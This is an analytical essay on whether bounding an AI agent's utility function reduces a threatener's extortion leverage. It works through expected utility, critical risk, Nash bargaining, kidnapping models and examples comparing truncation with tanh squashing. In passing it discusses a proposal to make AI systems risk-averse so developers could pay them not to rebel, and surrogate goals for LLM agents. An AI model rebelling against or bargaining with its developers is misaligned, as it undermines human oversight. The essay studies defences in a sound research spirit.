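# Does Bounding an Agent's Utility Reduce a Threatener's Leverage or Only Rescale It?

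## What are a bounded utility function and a threatener's leverage?

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The function is bounded if these numbers have both an upper and a lower limit, which restricts how good or bad the agent can consider any outcome. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed such limits as a defence against extortion. In *Change utility, reduce extortion*, Stuart Armstrong imagined a friendly AI system with an unbounded utility function. A hostile system could threaten it with harm of any size. Armstrong argued that the largest threats would become pointless if the designers cut the function off at some low level.

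An example in Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows why this may not be enough. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, but pressing it costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. If we add to Baumann's example that no outcome is worse for Bob than having no money, then his utility has a lowest value, and nobody can threaten him with a loss greater than $10,000. But Alice is already threatening to destroy all $10,000. If Bob is sure she will carry out her threat, he is still better off paying $1,000, or even $9,000, than refusing, so it is not obvious how the lowest value helps him.

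### Expected utility and its units

Bob will rarely be sure. An agent that does not know how a choice will turn out can multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. The total is the expected utility of that choice. Take Bob's dollars as his utilities, and suppose that Alice keeps her word if he pays. Paying is then worth 9,000. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Alice presses the button after a refusal, refusing is worth 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 0 = 7,000, and he pays. If he puts the chance at 5 per cent, refusing is worth 9,500, and he keeps his money. (The probability at which he switches is the critical risk.)

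A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 gives a reason to choose by expected utility. It shows that an agent will behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, provided its preferences meet four conditions. First, the agent can compare any two options. Second, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Third, if it ranks three outcomes as bad, middling and good, it finds some gamble between the bad and the good exactly as attractive as the middling one. Fourth, if it prefers one option to another, it still does when both are combined with the same chance of the same third outcome.

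The proof also shows how to find the numbers. We assign 0 to Bob's worst outcome, having no money, and 1 to his present $10,000. To place $9,000 on this scale, we offer Bob a choice between $9,000 for certain and a gamble that leaves him with $10,000 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. The utility of $9,000 is the *p* at which he is indifferent between the two. For Bob, who values every dollar equally, it is 0.9. For a more cautious man, it might be 0.98. That would be a real difference between the two men, and the cautious one would give in to a less credible threat.

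The 0 and the 1, on the other hand, were a free choice. Temperature works in the same way. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and nothing about water makes either number the right one. It would be a mistake to say that 30°C is three times as hot as 10°C, since the same two temperatures are 86 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Comparisons between intervals do survive the change of scale: the step from 10°C to 30°C is twice the step from 30°C to 40°C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. Utility is fixed to just this extent. Multiplying every number by the same positive amount, or adding a constant to all of them, is a rescaling, and it changes no choice the agent makes. (The technical name is a positive affine transformation.)

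Baumann uses this freedom in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* to assign the value zero to the outcome without any threat. The table shows the payoffs in the example, with Bob's also given on two other scales.

| Outcome | Alice's money | Bob's money | Bob's utility, present position at 0 | Bob's utility, worst at 0 and present position at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threat, or an empty one that Bob refuses | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0 | 1 |
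| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | −1,000 | 0.9 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | −10,000 | 0 |

The button is ten times as bad for Bob as the payment, whichever column is used. That ratio reflects Bob's preferences, but the figures of 10,000 and 1 depend on the choice of column.

### Floors, ceilings and how far away they are

A utility function is bounded below if it never goes below some number, and bounded above if it never exceeds some number. The floor is the lowest value the function can take or approach, and the ceiling is the highest. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utility, treats boundedness as equivalent to having a maximum and a minimum. That is slightly too strict, because a function can approach its floor without reaching it. For example, if an agent's utility is −*x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of people harmed, then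 utility is −0.5 with one victim, −0.9 with nine and −0.99 with ninety-nine, but no number of victims brings it to the floor of −1.

An unbounded utility function can still assign a finite utility to every outcome. If an agent's utility is the number of paperclips, for example, every possible heap has finite utility, but utility has no upper limit because a larger heap is always possible.

The status quo is the outcome the agent gets if nobody makes a threat. For Bob it is $10,000, and the most any threatener can put at stake is the distance in utility from there down to the floor. Bounding the agent's utility doesn't necessarily make that stake small, partly because the units of utility are arbitrary. Rescaling can turn a floor at −1 into a floor at −1,000,000. The distance to the floor is therefore meaningful only relative to another difference in utility, such as what the agent would lose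 by giving the threatener what it asks.

Those multiples can be enormous. Suppose an agent gives every human death the same weight and regards nothing as worse than the death of all eight billion or so people alive. Its utility has a lower bound, but a threatener able to bring about that worst outcome could still confront it with a loss eight billion times as bad as a single death. A reader commenting on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that a bound at some everyday figure looks like a failure to care about scale, and that a bound far enough away is in practice no different from having none. The author replied that the bound was very far up and that the essay had no practical aim. That reply would not be enough for a defence against extortion, which depends on where the bound falls.

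A utility function can also be bounded without anyone having designed it that way. If an agent has only finitely many possible outcomes, one is worst and one is best, so its utility function is bounded. This does not by itself make the agent immune to extortion. Rescaling cannot bound an unbounded utility function, because multiplying an unlimited range by a positive number leaves it unlimited. Whoever imposes a bound must therefore change some of the agent's preferences, though these may concern only outcomes that nobody could ever bring about.

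### Threats and trades

Baumann concedes that, on payoffs alone, extortion is equivalent to bargaining over the gains from a trade. Bob gives up $1,000 to keep $9,000 he would otherwise lose, and Alice is better off too. Baumann distinguishes the two by comparing each with a "default option". In a trade, both parties change what they do in a way that leaves each better off than under the default. In extortion, one party threatens to make the other worse off than under the default unless it receives something, and carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test, in which the threatened act harms the victim and the threatener would otherwise have no interest in performing it.

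Whether Bob's payment is extortion or trade depends on the default, as a change to the example shows. Suppose Bob's loss brings Alice $800 of new business, so that pressing the button earns her $300 after costs. By default, she now presses it and ends with $10,300, while Bob ends with nothing. If he pays her $1,000 not to press it, she ends with $11,000 and he ends with $9,000. Both are better off than under the default, so the payment is a trade. Yet Bob faces the same two outcomes as before, $9,000 or nothing. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, so unless an outcome's description includes how it came about, a floor on Bob's utility affects his willingness to pay an extortionist and his willingness to pay for protection from an ordinary misfortune in the same way.

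The notion of a default is vague, as Baumann says. One candidate is whatever a party would have done if it were only maximising its own utility, but by that standard a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is extortion of anyone selfish enough to walk past. Few people would call it that. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) raises a related difficulty for designers, which is that an AI system that wanted never to give in to blackmail might still want to bribe some of its enemies into an alliance. It is not straightforward to write a utility function that forbids one payment and allows the other. In the original Alice and Bob case, the default is clear enough because Alice has no reason to press the button except to make Bob pay.

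That also gives Bob a reason to doubt her, because once he has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. A threat's credibility is how much refusing raises the probability of the harm. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways threateners can make a threat credible: binding themselves irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or appearing irrational.

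Some threats do not need a message. The *acausal trade* entry on the forum LessWrong defines such trade as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no way to communicate or affect each other. In acausal extortion, the coercive counterpart, an agent works out that another agent would do harm unless it got certain behavior, and complies without receiving a demand.

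### Leverage, and what a defence might reduce

The threatened loss, *H*, is the utility of the status quo minus the utility of the outcome in which Alice presses the button. *C* is the utility Bob gives up by paying. In dollars, *H* is 10,000 and *C* is 1,000. Alice's leverage is the largest demand she could get Bob to meet, which may be far more than the $1,000 she asks for. It has to be measured in money, goods or actions, because if it were measured in Bob's utility, it would shrink by a factor of 10,000 between the table's dollar column and its last column, even though Bob would be handing over the same banknotes.

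A defence might aim to reduce a threatener's leverage, the number of threats made, or the harm done when threats are carried out, and one of these can fall while another rises. Suppose a hundred Bobs each face an Alice. Ninety-five pay the $1,000, and five refuse and lose everything. The Alices collect $95,000 and destroy $50,000. Now suppose a defence lowers the demand to $500 but leads ten Bobs to refuse and lose everything, instead of five. The Alices collect $45,000 and destroy $100,000. The Bobs' combined loss is $145,000 in both cases, but the Alices' profit, after the $500 that each press costs, falls from $92,500 to $40,000, which might persuade some of them not to make threats.

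One proposed defence, the surrogate goal, targets the third item and deliberately leaves the other two alone. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what really matters. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and if she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing he cares about. Baumann says in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a surrogate goal does not stop the victim from losing resources. Baumann also wants threats to remain about as attractive to make as before, because a defence that hurts threateners may give them a reason to punish whoever adopts it.

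Armstrong claims that the cut-off affects two of the three, reducing both the extorting system's leverage and the impact if that system acts on its threat. Evidence that it reduces the impact is not evidence that it reduces the leverage, because if the victim no longer minds an extreme atrocity more than a lesser one, the threatener may switch to threatening the lesser one and extract just as much.

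So far we have assumed that the victim responds to each threat separately. An agent could instead adopt a policy of refusing, which *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) recommends against a blackmailer who predicts the victim's answer before deciding whether to threaten. Until we examine that policy, we will keep assuming that the agent does what Bob did above, comparing the expected utility of paying with that of refusing for each threat and choosing whichever is higher.

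## What decides how much a threat can extract, and does the scale of utility matter?

Bob's decision comes down to two totals. If he refuses, he keeps the status quo unless Alice presses the button, and refusing raises the probability of that by *q*. His expected utility is then the status quo minus *qH*. If he pays, he gets the status quo minus *C*. An agent that compares only these two totals will pay when

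status quo − *C* ≥ status quo − *qH*.

The status quo cancels, which leaves *C* ≤ *qH*. Since *H* is positive, we can divide by it to get the payment rule, which is that the agent pays when *q* ≥ *C*/*H*. (If the two sides are equal, the agent is indifferent, and we assume that it pays.) Bob's critical risk is *C*/*H* = 1,000/10,000 = 0.1, so he paid at 30 per cent and refused at 5 per cent.

If we divide all of Bob's utilities by 10,000, *H* falls from 10,000 to 1 and *C* falls from 1,000 to 0.1, so *C*/*H* is still 0.1. At 30 per cent, paying is now worth 0.9 and refusing 0.7, instead of 9,000 and 7,000, so Bob still pays. No other rescaling would help him either, because a constant added to every utility drops out when we subtract one utility from another to get *H* or *C*, and a common multiplier drops out when we divide *C* by *H*.

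The *q* in the rule may be smaller than the probability of harm after a refusal. Suppose Alice would press the button with probability 30 per cent after a refusal and 10 per cent even after a payment. Her threat then has a credibility of only 20 per cent, because Bob runs the first ten points of risk whatever he does. (For Bob the threshold also drops slightly in this case, from 10 points to 9, because the $1,000 he has handed over is out of the button's reach.)

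*C* can also differ from the sum demanded. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann points out that giving in may encourage other people to make threats, and that this should be counted in the cost of giving in. If Bob expects that paying Alice will lead to two more demands of $1,000, and that he will pay those too, *C* is 3,000 and his critical risk is 0.3. A threat with 25 per cent credibility would then fail, though it would have worked if he had expected no further demands.

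### From the rule to dollars

Alice's leverage is the demand at which *C* reaches *qH*. If Bob values every dollar equally, a threat with 30 per cent credibility can extract up to $3,000. A more cautious Bob might have a utility equal to the square root of the number of dollars he has, which is 100 at his present $10,000 and 0 when he has nothing. Refusing the same threat gives him an expected utility of 70, the same as having $4,900 for certain, so he would pay up to $5,100.

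Both Bobs have their lowest utility at zero dollars. If we scale each one's utility from 0 to 1, neither can lose more than 1. Alice can still get $2,100 more out of the cautious Bob, because the same payment takes away a smaller share of the utility he would lose by falling to zero dollars.

### Ellsberg's critical risk

Ellsberg used the term "critical risk" in his lecture on blackmail, given in Boston in March 1959. The lecture treats a threat as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the answer or punish. An article about the lecture, reposted by InvestSMART in 2013, applies this analysis to bank robbery, where a teller loses little by complying, so even a doubtful threat can work.

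A definition with a formula appears in a companion piece drawn from the same lecture series, Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). The subject there is nuclear war. Soviet leaders can wait, or they can strike first for fear that the United States is about to strike them. Their critical risk is the probability of an American strike at which they would be indifferent between the two. In terms of Soviet utilities, it is

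(no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first).

This has the same form as *C*/*H*. The numerator is what the Soviets give up by acting on their fear, and the denominator is what they lose if they wait and the fear proves right. Suppose peace is worth 100, striking first 60 and being struck first 0. The critical risk is then (100 − 60)/(100 − 0) = 0.4.

One of Ellsberg's examples is a proposal to place vulnerable American missiles in Europe. He argued that the missiles would do little to make a Soviet first strike less attractive, but would make being struck first much worse for the Soviets. If the Soviet utility of being struck first falls from 0 to −100 in our numbers, the critical risk falls to 40/200 = 0.2, and the Soviets would strike on a weaker suspicion of an American attack. If Soviet utility had a floor at 0, the critical risk would stay at 0.4. So a floor can matter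 if it changes the denominator but not the numerator.

Ellsberg also considered a second index of how safe the situation was, the difference in expected utility between waiting and striking. If the chance of an American strike is 10 per cent, then with the first set of numbers waiting is worth 90, striking is worth 60, and the difference is 30. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference would be 0.3. Ellsberg explained in a footnote that the unit came from arbitrarily assigning values such as 0 and 100 to two outcomes. The critical risk does not depend on that choice of values.

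Ellsberg's *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970) uses the same idea to help explain why American threats worked on the Soviet Union in 1962 and failed against North Vietnam a few years later. The threatener has to get the victim's perceived risk above its critical risk, by raising the first or lowering the second. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets could comply without endangering their regime, and President Kennedy had privately told them that American missiles would leave Turkey, which presumably made complying even easier to accept. Ellsberg judged that North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher and its perceived risk much lower, and that the United States could do very little about either.

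He made this judgement after the event and put no figures on it, so it is a weak test of the theory. But it shows why the size of the threatened harm alone is a poor guide to how much a threat can extract. The United States could do terrible damage to North Vietnam, but the North Vietnamese leaders would also have lost a great deal by meeting its demands.

### Baumann's three ratios

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann describes extortion with three ratios. The first, *r*₁, is the threatener's gain if the victim pays, divided by the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat. For Alice, it is 1,000/500 = 2. The second, *r*₂, is the victim's loss from paying, divided by the additional loss if the threatener carries out the threat instead. For Bob, it is 1,000/9,000, or 1/9. The third, *t*, is the victim's loss divided by the threatener's loss if the threat is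 carried out, or 10,000/500 = 20.

Of the three, *r*₂ is the one that bears directly on Bob's answer. In our symbols it is *C*/(*H* − *C*), and a little algebra turns it into the critical risk:

*C*/*H* = *r*₂/(1 + *r*₂).

When *r*₂ is 1/9, this gives 0.1, as it should. Each ratio increases when the other does, so they carry the same information about Bob.

An agent that maximises expected utility one threat at a time provably pays when *q* is at least *r*₂/(1 + *r*₂). Baumann suggests, as heuristics, that extortion works well only if *r*₁ is above 1, *r*₂ is below 1 and *t* is above 1. None of these thresholds follows from the payment rule. An *r*₂ below 1 means a critical risk below one half, but the rule is the same on either side of one half. Baumann calls a demand for $9,000, which makes *r*₂ equal to 9, unreasonable because it is almost as bad as the threat itself. Yet if Bob is 95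 per cent sure that Alice will press the button, he pays, because paying is worth $1,000 to him and refusing is worth $500.

The other two ratios can influence Bob only through *q*. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000 instead of $500, *r*₁ would be 0.2, and Bob might well doubt that she would do it. Exactly how much he should doubt it is a question that Baumann leaves open. (*r*₁ also affects whether threatening is worth Alice's while in the first place.)

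The table shows what happens to the ratios when we divide Bob's utilities by 10,000 and leave Alice's alone.

| Ratio | What it compares | Bob's utility in dollars | Bob's utility divided by 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r*₁ | Alice's gain if Bob pays with her cost of pressing | 2 | 2 |
| *r*₂ | Bob's loss from paying with his further loss if she presses | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| *C*/*H* | Bob's loss from paying with his whole loss if she presses | 0.1 | 0.1 |
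| *t* | Bob's loss if she presses with Alice's own loss | 20 | 0.002 |

Three of the rows stay the same because each compares utilities within a single agent. *t* divides Bob's utility by Alice's, so it changes with the units of either. Many economists would call such a comparison meaningless. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) explains that the size of one person's unit of utility is arbitrary and unrelated to the size of another's. Baumann's example implicitly uses dollars as a common unit.

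This could mislead a designer. Rescaling Bob's utilities to the range from 0 to 1 lowers *t* from 20 to 0.002, far below Baumann's threshold, which makes Bob look almost impossible to extort even though Alice has the same button and he has the same reasons to pay. Rescaling doesn't change how two threats by the same person compare. A button that cost Alice all $10,000 of her own money would have a *t* one-twentieth as large as the original button's, in any units.

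### When the victim can make an offer

Baumann asks what happens if threateners can choose the size of their threats and demands, and says a formal account would be valuable. The economist Reinhard Selten had already published one for demands in 1976, in a model of kidnapping. *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) describes the original game and extends it.

A kidnapper demands a ransom *D*, and the family replies with an offer *x*, which can be anything from nothing to the full amount. The kidnapper never gains by killing the hostage, so the threat needs some other source of credibility. Selten assumed that a low offer might provoke the kidnapper into killing the hostage against his own interest, with probability

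*a*(1 − *x*/*D*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.5, a family that offers nothing faces a 50 per cent risk, one that offers half the ransom faces 25 per cent, and one that offers everything faces none. If the hostage dies, the family pays no ransom but suffers a loss *W*, which the model measures in money.

Suppose *W* is $900,000, *a* is 0.5 and the police never catch anyone. If the family could only pay in full or refuse, the kidnapper could get 0.5 × 900,000 = $450,000 under the payment rule. But because the family can haggle, its best response to a demand for $450,000 is to offer $225,000. There is then a 75 per cent chance that the kidnapper releases the hostage, so the family's expected loss is 0.75 × 225,000 + 0.25 × 900,000 = $393,750, less than the $450,000 it would lose by paying in full.

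Without capture, the largest demand that the family meets in full is *W* × *a*/(1 + *a*), or $300,000 here. If the kidnapper demands more, he gets less, because each dollar added to the offer reduces the risk by less when the demand is larger. The family's best offer is $150,000 if he demands $600,000, and nothing if he demands $900,000. He therefore does best to demand exactly $300,000. The family's ability to make an offer has cut his leverage by a third, and the cut could never exceed half because *a* is below 1.

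A chance of capture raises the kidnapper's best demand but leaves him worse off. If the police catch him after he releases the hostage, the family gets its money back. With a 25 per cent chance of capture, the family is willing to pay $400,000, since it expects to lose only three-quarters of it. The kidnapper's expected ransom is still $300,000, but he now also risks punishment.

Rescaling the family's utilities changes none of these figures. Suppose the hostage's death is as bad for the family as losing *W* dollars, where *W* is 900,000. Dividing all of the family's utilities by 10,000 shrinks the value of a dollar and the badness of the death by the same factor, so *W* stays the same. If the death became half as bad while a dollar mattered as much as before, the best demand would fall by half.

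The extension by Iqbal and colleagues contains a case of this kind. They allow the chance of capture to depend on whether the kidnapper killed the hostage, and they assume that a killing is worse for the family if the killer remains free. Suppose that it is as bad as losing $900,000 if he escapes and $600,000 if the police catch him. If they catch half of all killers, but nobody who releases a hostage, the average loss from a killing is $750,000, and the best demand drops from $300,000 to $250,000. (Their text describes the demand as rising when the police catch more killers, but their formula gives a fall whenever capture makes the family's loss smaller.)

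Selten's game simplifies a good deal. It treats the kidnapper's temper as a fixed number that everyone knows, and it sets no limit on what the family can afford. But it shows that the payment rule gives the most a threatener could get from a victim who must answer yes or no, and that a victim who can make a counteroffer may give up less.

### Bargaining under threat

Alice and Bob might also negotiate, with neither having to accept the other's figure. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash looked for the agreement that two rational people would reach. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. Each side first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and these two threats together determine the disagreement point, meaning the utilities that both would end up with. The two then bargain, knowing what each would get without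 an agreement.

Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If Alice and Bob fail to agree, Alice presses the button and has $9,500, and Bob has nothing. If Bob pays her *D* dollars instead, she gains *D* + 500 over disagreement and he gains 10,000 − *D*. With utilities in dollars, the product is largest at a payment of $4,750, where each gains $5,250 and the product is about 27.6 million. It is 13.5 million for a payment of $1,000 and 9.5 million for $9,000.

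If we divide Bob's utilities by 10,000, each of these products is also divided by 10,000. The same agreement still has the largest product, so Bob still pays $4,750. Nash made this property one of his four axioms. As *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* states it, if we multiply each player's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, the solution must change in the same way, so that it picks out the same agreement as before. Nash proved that the solution that maximises the product is the only one that satisfies all four axioms.

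Nash assumed the axiom, so citing it as proof that scale is irrelevant would be circular. The argument for it, as *Rational Bargaining* (2026) explains, is that we are free to rescale a person's utilities, so the solution should not depend on which scale we pick. But the shape of the utility function does affect the result. The cautious Bob, whose utility is the square root of his money, would pay $6,500.

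When both sides value every dollar equally, the payment is half the difference between Bob's loss in a disagreement and Alice's, or (10,000 − 500)/2 = $4,750. If Alice could also threaten to destroy only $5,000 at a cost of $100 to herself, that threat would bring her $2,450, so she would choose the larger one. A button that cost her the full $10,000 would bring her nothing. Nash's model gives Baumann's third heuristic a firmer basis, because with both losses measured in dollars, a threat extracts something exactly when *t* is above 1.

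The model can also assess counterthreats. Baumann imagines giving Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, a disagreement costs her $2,500 and him $11,000 (he would have to go into debt). This reduces *r*₁ from 2 to 0.4 and *t* from 20 to 4.4, and the payment in Nash's model falls to $4,250. But it also lowers Bob's critical risk for a $1,000 demand from 0.1 to about 0.09, because a disagreement has become worse for him. The counterthreat may make Alice less likely to press, but if her threat remains equally credible, Bob is slightly more willing to pay.

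Nash's theory assumes that both sides will carry out their threats if the negotiation fails, but Alice would rather not carry out hers. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) acknowledge that enforcing threats is a problem in Nash's one-off setting. They offer a firmer foundation for his solution and find the problem much less serious when the two parties deal with each other repeatedly and can write contracts. For a single encounter with a threatener who can't commit to carrying out her threat, $4,750 is probably too high.

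The scale of utility matters in some settings. *Rational Bargaining* gives the example of utilities that represent what people are willing to pay. Rescaling would destroy that information, so the invariance axiom has to be dropped. Dropping it, along with some other changes, gives the utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the two utilities. Suppose a mediator applied that solution to Alice and Bob. With both utilities in dollars, the sum is $20,000 whatever Bob pays. If Bob's designers had divided his utilities by 10,000, each dollar that moved from him to Alice would raise the sum, so the mediator would tell him to hand over everything, and he would be worse off than without the rescaling.

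### What a bound has to change

Unlike that mediator, a threatener doesn't add Bob's utility to her own. She cares about what he will do, which depends on the ratios between his possible gains and losses. Scaling down all his utilities by the same factor therefore doesn't protect him, even if they then all lie between 0 and 1. A bound can make a difference only if it changes how much he loses by giving in relative to how much he would lose if the threat were carried out.

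If Bob's critical risk starts at 0.1, a bound can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the bound halves *H* but doesn't change *C*, the critical risk rises to 0.2, and a threat with 15 per cent credibility no longer works. If it halves both, the critical risk stays at 0.1 and Bob behaves as before. If it halves *H* but cuts *C* to a tenth, the critical risk falls to 0.02. The worst that anyone can do to Bob is then half as bad as before, yet he will pay $1,000 to avoid a 2 per cent chance of it.

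## Which ways of bounding utility change what a threat can extract?

Suppose an AI agent runs a shipping company. A hacker demands $10,000 and threatens to destroy cargo worth $1 million if the agent refuses. The company has far more than $1 million in assets, and its owners value every dollar equally. Let *v* be the change in the company's assets from today's level, in thousands of dollars. Then *v* is 0 now, −10 if the agent pays and −1,000 if the hacker carries out the threat.

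If the agent's utility is *v*, its critical risk is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. The owners want it to resist weak threats better. We already know that rescaling its utility will not help. They could instead truncate it, treating every outcome beyond a cut-off as equal to the cut-off, or squash it, passing *v* through a smooth function that keeps the order of outcomes but flattens towards a limit.

A convenient squashing function is the hyperbolic tangent,

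tanh(*x*) = (e^*x* − e^−*x*)/(e^*x* + e^−*x*).

The graph of tanh(*x*) is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0 with a slope of 1 and levels off at −1 and 1. At *x* = −0.1 its value is −0.0997, at −1 it is −0.76, and at −10 it is within a hundred-millionth of −1. Designers can choose how soon the curve flattens by dividing *v* by a constant before applying tanh. With tanh(*v*/100), a loss of $100,000 takes the agent about three-quarters of the way to its floor, while with tanh(*v*/10,000) the same drop requires a loss of $10 million.

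The table compares the options. Utility at the status quo is 0 in every row, and the last column gives the hacker's leverage if his threat has a credibility of 5 per cent.

| Agent's utility | If it pays | If it loses the cargo | Critical risk | Largest demand it will meet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *v* | −10 | −1,000 | 1% | $50,000 |
| *v*/1,000 (rescaled) | −0.01 | −1 | 1% | $50,000 |
| *v* truncated at −100 | −10 | −100 | 10% | $5,000 |
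| tanh(*v*/100) | −0.0997 | −1.0000 | about 10% | $5,004 |
| tanh(*v*/10,000) | −0.0010 | −0.0997 | about 1% | $49,834 |

Truncating utility at −100 cuts the hacker's leverage by nine-tenths, and using tanh(*v*/100) cuts it by almost exactly as much. Using tanh(*v*/10,000) saves the company only $166, even though it has the same lower bound of −1 as tanh(*v*/100).

This is because tanh(*x*) is very close to *x* when *x* is small. The gap is roughly *x*³/3, which at *x* = −0.1 is 0.0003, or a third of 1 per cent of *x*. Losing the cargo takes *v*/10,000 only to −0.1, so over the range the hacker can affect, the function is practically the straight line *v*/10,000, which only rescales *v*. The slope of tanh(*v*/10,000) at the bottom of the threatened drop is still 99 per cent of its slope at the top, compared with less than a hundred-millionth for tanh(*v*/100).

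Dividing *v* by 1,000 gives a critical risk of 1.3 per cent, and dividing it by 10 gives 76 per cent. So whether squashing helps against this threat depends on whether the curve flattens before *v* reaches −1,000. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that a very distant bound makes no practical difference, and these figures quantify that objection.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives a similar example involving gains. It proposes training AI systems to value each additional dollar less than the one before, so that developers could pay them not to rebel. One utility function it considers is 1 − e^(−0.000001*w*), where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars, which can never exceed 1. Yet a system with this function is about indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, which is almost how an agent with linear utility would choose. The bound noticeably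 affects the system's choices only when millions of dollars are at stake. It would then prefer a 51 per cent chance of roughly $3.94 million to a 50 per cent chance of any sum, however large.

### The average-slope condition

We can work out in general when a change to the utility function helps. Call the agent's original utility *u*, and its value at the status quo *u*₀. Paying takes the agent down to *u*₀ − *C*, and the threatened harm takes it down to *u*₀ − *H*. Now replace *u* by *f*(*u*), where *f* is an increasing function. The payment rule is the same as before, but with new losses in it, so the critical risk becomes

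[*f*(*u*₀) − *f*(*u*₀ − *C*)] / [*f*(*u*₀) − *f*(*u*₀ − *H*)].

The numerator is the drop in the new utility if the agent pays. Dividing it by *C* gives the average slope of *f* over that drop. Dividing the denominator by *H* gives the average slope of *f* over the whole threatened drop. The formula therefore comes to

new critical risk = (*C*/*H*) × (average slope over the demand) / (average slope over the whole drop).

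The critical risk rises only if *f* is less steep, on average, over the whole threatened drop than over the part of it that the demand covers. If *f* is a rescaling, it has the same slope everywhere, the two averages cancel and nothing changes. Truncation at −100 leaves the slope over the demand at 1, but the whole drop of 1,000 now costs the agent only 100, an average slope of 0.1. The ratio of the slopes is 10, which takes the critical risk from 1 to 10 per cent. For tanh(*v*/100) the ratio is 9.97, and for tanh(*v*/10,000) it is 1.003. (Truncation is not strictly increasing, because it is flat below the cut-off, but the formula works as long as the harm still costs the agent something.)

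The test applies to one particular demand, so to find out whether the threatener's leverage falls, we apply it to the largest demand that would have succeeded before the change. At 5 per cent credibility, that demand was $50,000. Under truncation at −100, the average slope is 1 over a drop of 50 but 0.1 over the whole drop, so the agent now refuses the demand and the threatener has less leverage.

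If a designer wants the critical risk never to fall, for any demand, any harm and any starting point within some range, then *f* must be convex, meaning that it never gets steeper as outcomes get worse. Truncation from below is convex, and so is tanh below zero. The designer has to avoid a concave function, which gets steeper as outcomes get worse. The cautious Bob of the previous section had a concave function, which is why Alice could extract more from him than from the Bob who valued every dollar equally.

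A theorem that the economist John Pratt proved in 1964 covers both shapes. *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024) states it as four equivalent conditions on a pair of utility functions for money. One is that the first function is a concave function of the second. Another is an inequality between ratios of utility differences, which must hold for every choice of amounts. For our three outcomes, the ratio is Baumann's *r*₂. A third is that the agent with the more concave function has at least as high a risk premium for every risk. The premium is how much less than the average result a person would accept to be rid of the risk. So an agent that is more averse to every risk has a critical risk at least as low for every threat, and one that is less averse has a critical risk at least as high.

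The theorem also gives a reason not to judge a bounding function by how sharply its graph bends. Bending is usually measured by the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, points out that rescaling a utility function changes its second derivative, so we cannot predict the agent's behaviour from the second derivative alone. If we multiply tanh(*v*/10,000) by a million, the second derivative grows a millionfold, but the agent gives in to the same threats. The negative of the second derivative divided by the slope does correspond to behaviour, because rescaling multiplies both by the same number and leaves the ratio unchanged.

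A bounded function can fail the test badly. Suppose a system with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.000001*w*) has $10 million, and someone demands $100,000 and threatens to take everything. If its wealth cannot fall below zero, its utility is bounded on both sides, between 0 and 1. With linear utility, its critical risk would be 1 per cent. With this function it is about 0.0005 per cent, so the system would pay the $100,000 to avoid a one in 200,000 chance of losing everything. The curve is nearly flat at $10 million, so losing $100,000 hardly matters to the system, but it is steepest near zero, where the system would end up if the threat were carried out. This doesn't count against using such a function for the proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which depends on the system preferring a safe payment to a risky rebellion. But a designer who wanted a defence against extortion would need a function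 that is flat near zero wealth instead.

### What else the owners have changed

*Risk-Averse AIs* points out that utility differences show how an agent chooses between gambles, but that we cannot infer from them how hard it will work for something. When the owners of the shipping company flatten the agent's utility below −100, the agent still prefers to keep its cargo. The flattening changes which risks it will run to save $10,000, including risks that don't come from hackers.

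Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a storm destroys the same $1 million of cargo, and an insurer offers full cover for $10,000. With linear utility the agent buys it, since the premium costs 10 units of utility and the expected loss is 50. With utility truncated at −100, the expected loss is only 5, so the agent declines. The same figures lead it to refuse a threat with 5 per cent credibility, which saves the owners $10,000 each time, but each refusal of insurance leaves them worse off by $40,000 on average.

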